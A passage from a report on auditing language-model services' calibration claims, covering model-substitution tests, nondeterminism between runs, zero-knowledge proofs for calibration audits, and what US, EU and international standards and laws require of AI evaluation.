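Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that they classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. They then simulated providers that sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of these cases in 13 of 16 set-ups. At that size, it cost less than $0.16 in service charges and took two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics processor. In one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer, and the replies were long, the test caught at most 7% of cases, even when a quarter of requests were diverted. The false-alarm rates assume that the 26 services were honest, which the researchers judged from documentation and a short test of the temperature setting.

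The test is designed to pass versions with compressed weights, because the honest configurations include them. This is a serious gap for a calibration audit, since compression can raise a model's ECE considerably. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead counts a 4-bit version as a substitution, and uses ordinary prompts so that a provider cannot easily recognise the audit. In their comparison, Mei and colleagues recalibrated an adapted version of that test to accept the same range of honest settings, and it then never detected the 10% substitutions. An auditor therefore has to decide which altered versions still count as the same model before choosing a test.

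Neither test works for proprietary models, because both need the weights. An auditor can compare a reseller's version of such a model with the official service, but has no independent reference for checking the official service itself.

### Variation between repeated runs

Even with the right model, a repeated test may give a slightly different figure, including at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which can change with the other requests the service is processing at the same time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this as a main reason services give varying answers. Special software can make the outputs identical, but it has some drawbacks.

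The rounding affects confidence as well as answers. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open models repeatedly on chips from NVIDIA and Huawei. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. An answer with a confidence near 0.7 could therefore fall in different bins on different runs.

It is less clear how much accuracy varies. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports changes of a few percentage points between runs at fixed settings, mostly in reasoning models. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports double-digit changes. Both cite work by Atil and colleagues. An auditor should measure the variation on the service in question instead of assuming a typical value. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows one way to do this. It tests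 each language model in 12 runtime configurations and computes the standard deviation of both its accuracy and the probability of its top token.

The software that runs a model can change a reported figure more than rounding does. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models at temperature 0 on the same hardware with six programs. On school mathematics problems, a small DeepSeek model got 78.5% right with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama. This was the largest difference in the main tests. In half of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the best and worst programs were at most 3.2 points apart. A further test on a different chip found a largest difference of 17.2 points. Pape and colleagues did not measure calibration, but if the DeepSeek model had stated an average confidence of 0.80 in both cases, its overconfidence would have risen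 from 0.015 to 0.18. They also searched 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely name the program they used.

An auditor should ask which software produced the published figure and run the test several times. A discrepancy is suspicious only if it is larger than both the variation between runs and the sampling error.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A provider may want to prove that a figure is right without showing anyone its model. Two cryptographic tools make this possible.

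To make a *commitment*, the provider feeds the model's weights and a random number into a public formula and publishes the resulting code. The code reveals nothing about the weights, and the provider cannot feasibly find a different model that gives the same code.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The statement might be "the committed model gives option B a probability of 0.83 on question 17". Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, but checking it usually takes little. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *verifiable testing* for proofs that a reported metric comes from the committed model, the declared test data and the agreed procedure.

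Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, designed such a proof for calibration. They were concerned that a provider could deliberately lower a model's confidence for some people to justify refusing them service. An accuracy test would miss this because the model's answers would stay the same. A calibration test can detect it because those answers would be right more often than their confidence implied. The audit has four steps:

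1. The provider commits to its model. The auditor supplies a *reference dataset* of labelled questions and sets the number of bins and the largest acceptable gap.
2. For each question, the provider proves which probabilities the committed model outputs. The highest one is the confidence.
3. The provider assigns each answer to a confidence bin without revealing which one. Hidden totals record the number of answers, the sum of the confidences and the number of right answers in each bin, and the provider proves that it updated them correctly.
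4. The provider proves whether the gap between accuracy and confidence is within the limit in every bin. The auditor learns only "pass" or "fail".

Checking every bin is stricter than checking ECE, because a low ECE can hide a large gap in a small bin.

The researchers tested the method by tampering with five models. The table shows how much of each dataset they targeted and how the tampering affected calibration.

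| Dataset and task | Share targeted | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in the affected bin | Proof time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points, three classes | 5.3% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.372 | 0.03 s |
| Credit, loan repayment | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 s |
| Adult, income above $50,000 | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 s |
| CIFAR-100, objects in images | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 | under 333 s |
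| UTKFace, age from a photo | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 s |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest allowing an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. With a limit of 0.03, the tampered Adult and Credit models would both pass an overall ECE check, even though the affected bins were off by 0.092 and 0.114. The limit for single bins may need to be looser, because a bin with few answers can show a gap of 0.03 by chance.

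The bin figure for Adult still understates the effect on the people targeted, because the bin also contained other people, who diluted the effect. The tampering was meant to give the targeted people a confidence of 0.55, but the model was right about them 76% of the time, so their gap was about 0.21. Checking bins therefore does not replace checking groups separately.

The CIFAR-100 result is harder to interpret. Changing the confidence of 1% of the answers can raise a binned ECE by at most 0.02, but the reported rise was 0.116. Either the tampering also changed the model's confidence on many other images, or one of the figures is wrong. If it affected other images, a more precisely targeted change would be harder to detect from overall ECE than the table suggests.

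### Limits of the proof

The check takes much longer for larger models. Checking the 9,769 people in the Adult reference dataset takes about two hours, at 0.73 seconds each. Checking 10,000 images at 333 seconds each would take about 39 days and require the two parties to exchange 12.7 terabytes of data. These times are for one laptop, and those for the image models are partly estimates. A provider could spread the work over many machines, but the model that takes 333 seconds per image has only about 25 million parameters, while many language models have billions.

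The audit also cannot detect errors for kinds of people who are missing from the reference dataset. Tampering became harder to detect as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted cases from that dataset. The researchers treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of tampering, because a model can be miscalibrated without tampering. The proof covers the arithmetic but not the labels, so a wrong label would distort the result as it does in an ordinary test.

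A certificate based on questions that the provider knew beforehand may not hold for new ones, so the auditor should draw the questions after the provider has fixed its model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine earlier schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy, and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable to a provider that prepares for the audit. For properties such as accuracy, they propose that the provider first commits to its model, the auditor then draws the questions, and the provider produces the proof last. The calibration audit can follow this order if the auditor keeps the reference dataset secret until the provider has committed. Rabanser and colleagues also describe a less demanding version in which the provider supplies the reference dataset, but the auditor then has to trust that it is representative.

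Luck and colleagues calculate how many fresh questions an accuracy audit needs. Suppose a provider claims an error rate of at most 10%, and the auditor passes the model if it gets no more than 12% of 10,000 questions wrong. A model that meets the claim has less than a 0.1% chance of failing, and a model with a true error rate above 14% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. With 40,000 questions, the pass threshold can drop from 12% to 11%, and the same guarantee covers models with true error rates above 12%. A similar guarantee for every confidence bin would take at least as many answers in each bin. The auditor also needs a new set of questions for each audit, because the provider has seen the old one.

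A certificate applies only to the committed model. To show that users get that model, the provider can attach a proof to every answer, but each proof takes 333 seconds, which is too long for a customer to wait. Trusted hardware is faster. It runs the model in a protected part of the chip and issues a signed statement of which software and weights are running. Cai and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA chip. The model generated 15% fewer tokens per second for a single request and less than 3% fewer for 64 simultaneous requests. The provider has to agree to use such hardware, and the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

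## What standards, guidelines and laws require

Providers have little reason to accept trusted hardware or audits with fresh questions unless a customer, a journal or a law requires them. The main official US, EU and international texts on testing AI require much less. None sets a maximum calibration error, and most let the developer choose the metric. Only the EU's AI Act is itself law.

### NIST's framework and playbook

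The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance for any sector and use. Its list of recommended outcomes, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), includes performance testing with "associated measures of uncertainty". Uncertainty here means the margin of error of a test result, not a model's confidence in its answer. The framework also recommends that developers document their test sets and metrics, test under conditions similar to real use, and involve people who did not build the system. A developer could do all this by measuring only accuracy, without recording the model's confidence.

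NIST's companion playbook is more specific. Its section on testing, *Measure*, suggests confidence intervals, separate results by group, such as age or sex, and performance limits that the organisation sets for itself. It also suggests documenting metrics that the developer considered but did not use, which would show whether the developer had tried several confidence signals before publishing one. The playbook lists the bootstrap as a standard way to measure variation, but this is risky for calibration error, given what Sun and colleagues found.

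NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice in the web edition, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The playbook will change after the framework does, and this instruction seems more likely to affect its advice on subgroups than its advice on statistics.

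### AI 800-2 and AI 800-3

In January 2026, NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March.

One reply, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), objected that the draft has no practice for asking a model how confident it is. The researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They recommended adding calibration, discrimination and proper scoring rules, as well as a warning about grading errors. On a customer-service benchmark, removing tasks with known grading errors improved the confidence scores of nearly every agent. The remaining tasks may also have been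 easier, which alone would lower an overconfident agent's calibration error, but the improvement is consistent with the experiments on marking.

AI 800-3, published in February 2026, deals with the margin of error. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on the fixed questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different intervals. Suppose a test has n questions and a model answers each one k times. Let w be the average variance of a single attempt at a question, and v the variance of the model's true success rate between questions. Then the squared standard errors are

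$$\text{benchmark: }\frac{w}{nk}\qquad\qquad\text{generalized: }\frac{w}{nk}+\frac{v}{n}$$

For example, if a model always gets 100 of 200 questions right and gets each of the other 100 right half the time, w is 0.125 and v is 0.0625. With one attempt per question, the standard error is 0.025 for benchmark accuracy and 0.031 for generalized accuracy. With ten attempts per question, the benchmark error falls to 0.008, but the generalized error falls only to 0.019 because repeating the same questions provides no information about other questions. The margins published in ConfidenceBench are for benchmark accuracy.

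NIST also fitted regression models that estimate the difficulty of each question, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The regression models often gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions. They can also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% accuracy on each of two reasoning tasks, but their results varied more between questions on one task and more between attempts on the other. A confidence signal based on the question alone can predict only the variation between questions, so it can potentially predict more of the variation on the first task. However, NIST developed the method for accuracy, and it does not correct the folding bias in ECE.

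Names have changed, which affects searches for later versions. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name* that a White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence", while legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST's next evaluation draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801 rather than as part of the AI 800 series.

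International guidance adds little on calibration. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a network of government institutes whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. That document, NAAIMES (2026), excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, so it gives no guidance on how large a calibration error is acceptable.

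### The ISO/IEC specification and its replacement

*Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (ISO/IEC TS 4213, 2022) is a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It is voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it. It defines measures of how well a classifier sorts cases, such as accuracy, precision, recall and the ROC curve. It also covers significance tests, which show how sure an evaluator can be of a difference in performance. The specification sets no pass mark, and calibration error is not one of its main measures.

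A full international standard will replace it. On 29 May 2026 the draft, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The draft's scope is wider but does not list free-text generation, so an auditor could apply it more easily to Jev's choice among 77 categories than to a chatbot's written answers.

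### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, rank job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and requires providers to state the level and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could affect accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

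Neither article mentions calibration, confidence intervals or any particular metric. The provider of a credit-scoring system could declare that the system classifies 91% of applicants correctly and omit how well its predicted risks match actual defaults. The provider could also declare a Brier score, but the articles don't require one. They don't cover a general-purpose assistant unless someone puts it to a high-risk use.

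The original 2024 text applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the supporting standards were late. Providers' deadlines are now set by the amended law.

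Those standards matter because the Act leaves "appropriate" undefined. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to write standards on accuracy and other subjects. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. A calibration requirement could enter European practice this way without a change to the Act. Article 15 also requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage measurement methods.

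### Clinical models and medical devices

TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. It is voluntary, though a journal can require it for publication. Unlike the texts above, it names calibration, along with discrimination and clinical usefulness, as a kind of performance researchers may measure. Researchers should list every measure and plot they used, justify the sample size, and give confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. They should also describe who assessed the outcomes and give enough detail for others to apply the model. The checklist does not prescribe a metric or a threshold, so a paper can comply even if it reports that its model is badly calibrated.

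The US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. Such guidance contains recommendations, while medical device law imposes the duty to obtain authorisation. The draft recommends that makers describe how they established the *reference standard* (the best available judgement of each patient's true condition) and how uncertain that judgement is. It also recommends reporting confidence intervals and subgroup results. The right metric depends on what the device does, and the draft sets no common calibration limit.

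A separate FDA guidance document covers *predetermined change control plans*, which let a maker obtain advance approval for specified changes to its model and for the tests that each new version must pass. An auditor therefore needs the version number, because a calibration figure from the original submission may not describe the model that a hospital now uses.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) takes a similar approach in a framework for bank examiners, which includes testing, performance monitoring, auditability and independent challenge for uses such as credit decisions. The framework groups systems into illustrative risk tiers instead of applying one test to all.

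### What the texts give an auditor

The table compares the texts by the details an auditor needs. Each entry describes what the text covers, and "no" means the text has no specific provision.

| | NIST framework and playbook | AI 800-2 draft and AI 800-3 | ISO/IEC TS 4213 | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | TRIPOD+AI | FDA draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | No | No | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | No |
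| Calibration metric | No | No | No | No | Named, not fixed | Not fixed |
| Threshold | Organisation's choice | No | No | "Appropriate" accuracy | No | Depends on device |
| Confidence signal | No | No | No | No | Model output | Model output |
| Grader | Test tools | Debugging advice | Reference labels | No | Outcome and assessors | Reference standard |
| Sample size | Test sets | Attempts per question | Test data | No | Justification | Study design |
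| Binning | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Interval | Suggested | Yes, for accuracy | Significance tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy | Developer's metric | Yes | Yes | Must be declared | Researcher's metric | Maker's metric |
| Subgroup results | Suggested | Through item-level results | Representative data | When appropriate | Yes | Yes |
| Model version | System configuration | Test settings | Algorithm and parameters | In other parts of the Act | Full model | Yes |
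| Independent checking | People outside the development team | No | No | For some systems, under other articles | No | Agency review |

The clinical texts come closest to a complete list, partly because clinical models naturally output a risk. In texts that start from a classifier's decisions, the probability behind each decision can be a minor detail. The binding text is one of the least specific about measurement, so a provider could declare accuracy as required and still leave an auditor unable to reproduce a calibration score.

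Item-level results would supply the missing information on binning, intervals and subgroups. The AI 800-2 draft recommends that evaluators consider releasing them, but its practices do not include collecting the system's confidence for each item.

NIST has also begun to supply tests itself. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the agency's new programme grades models on data that developers do not have, which addresses the need for questions that models have not already seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will at first concentrate on models that process images as well as text.

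### What metrology asks of a measurement

In metrology, the science of measurement, "calibration" has a slightly different meaning. To calibrate a thermometer, a laboratory compares its readings with known temperatures. Similarly, a reliability diagram compares a model's stated confidence (the reading) with how often its answers are right (the reference). Metrologists would ask three things of any score that summarises this comparison.

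First, the evaluator has to define the quantity being measured, which metrologists call the *measurand*. A definition such as "the ECE of model A" also has to specify the prompt, the grader and the questions, because changing any of these changes the true value as well as the estimate. For example, the measurand could be the population calibration error of the confidence that version 2 of the model states when it answers a given prompt, for a specified kind of question and a specified standard for right answers. The kind of question is often the least well-defined part. An evaluator can draw a random sample from a bank's customer messages, but not from "exam questions", because there is no complete list of them.

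Second, the result needs *traceability*, a documented chain of comparisons that links it to an accepted reference, with the uncertainty of each link. For forecasts, the chain can be short. Nel compared confidences with the settled outcomes of public events, and Michael and colleagues used official life tables. For free-text answers, the chain runs from the automatic mark to a human check and then to the evidence for the reference answer. If a model judge marks every answer and no one has measured its error rate, the uncertainty of the first link is unknown and the result is not traceable. Outcomes can serve as the reference for a probability, which has no unit and therefore no equivalent of a standard kilogram.

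The third requirement is to state an uncertainty that covers every important source of error. Metrologists list these sources in an *uncertainty budget*. Suppose a model always states 0.85 confidence, and a grader marks 700 of its 1,000 answers right. Human reviewers check the grader on 250 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and find that it rejects 5% of the right answers and accepts 2% of the wrong ones. The corrected accuracy is (0.70 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.02), or 0.731, so the model is overconfident by 0.119. Results also vary between equally reasonable prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

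| Source of uncertainty | Contribution to the standard error |
|---|---|
| Sample of 1,000 answers | 0.016 |
| Estimated share of right answers rejected | 0.011 |
| Estimated share of wrong answers accepted | 0.004 |
| Choice among reasonable prompts | 0.010 |
| Combined | 0.022 |

If the sources of uncertainty are independent, the evaluator squares their contributions, adds them and takes the square root. The 95% interval is then 0.119 ± 0.043, compared with ± 0.031 from sampling alone. The calculation is simple because average overconfidence keeps its sign. ECE would also need a correction for folding bias, the upward bias caused by taking absolute values.

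Published calibration scores often meet the first requirement in part and seldom meet the third, since an error bar usually covers only one source of variation. NIST's AI 800-2 draft draws on the agency's guide to measurement uncertainty, according to the Princeton University comment. But NIST's report on ARIA, a pilot programme for evaluating AI systems, lists capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty as still under development.

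### Fixed requirements or the user's choice

The main argument for a fixed metric is that a provider who only has to disclose a metric can pick a flattering one. The choice of bins alone could double GPT-5.2's ECE on the same exam answers, and either figure would satisfy a duty to disclose "the calibration error". A fixed procedure would make results comparable, and a fixed threshold would be easier to enforce, because it is hard to prove that a provider missed an "appropriate" level that nobody has defined.

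The opposing argument is that the same calibration error can have very different consequences. If a medical system states 0.98 confidence and is right 95% of the time, users see two and a half times as many errors as they expect. If a quiz assistant states 0.70 and is right 67% of the time, they see only 10% more than they expect. Both systems have an ECE of 0.03. NIST generally leaves it to the organisation that uses the system to judge these consequences. Its measurement resource centre lists methods and metrics, but NIST states that listing a metric does not mean it endorses the metric or has found it suitable. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one test for everyone.

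A poorly chosen threshold could also fail well-calibrated models. If a rule required ECE to be no more than 0.05, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 0.9 would fail more often than not by chance on a test with 200 answers and ten bins. The rule would therefore need to specify a minimum sample size and a binning method. It would also need a separate measure of discrimination to detect a model that gives every answer the same confidence.

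These arguments apply to different parts of a requirement. Comparing results requires a shared procedure, so a standard could specify the confidence signal, the marking checks and the calculation for each type of task. The acceptable error depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which a medical or banking regulator can judge better than the writers of a general standard. The regulator could also apply its limit to the upper end of the confidence interval instead of to the estimate. A provider with a small test would have a wide interval and probably fail, which would give it a reason to collect more data.
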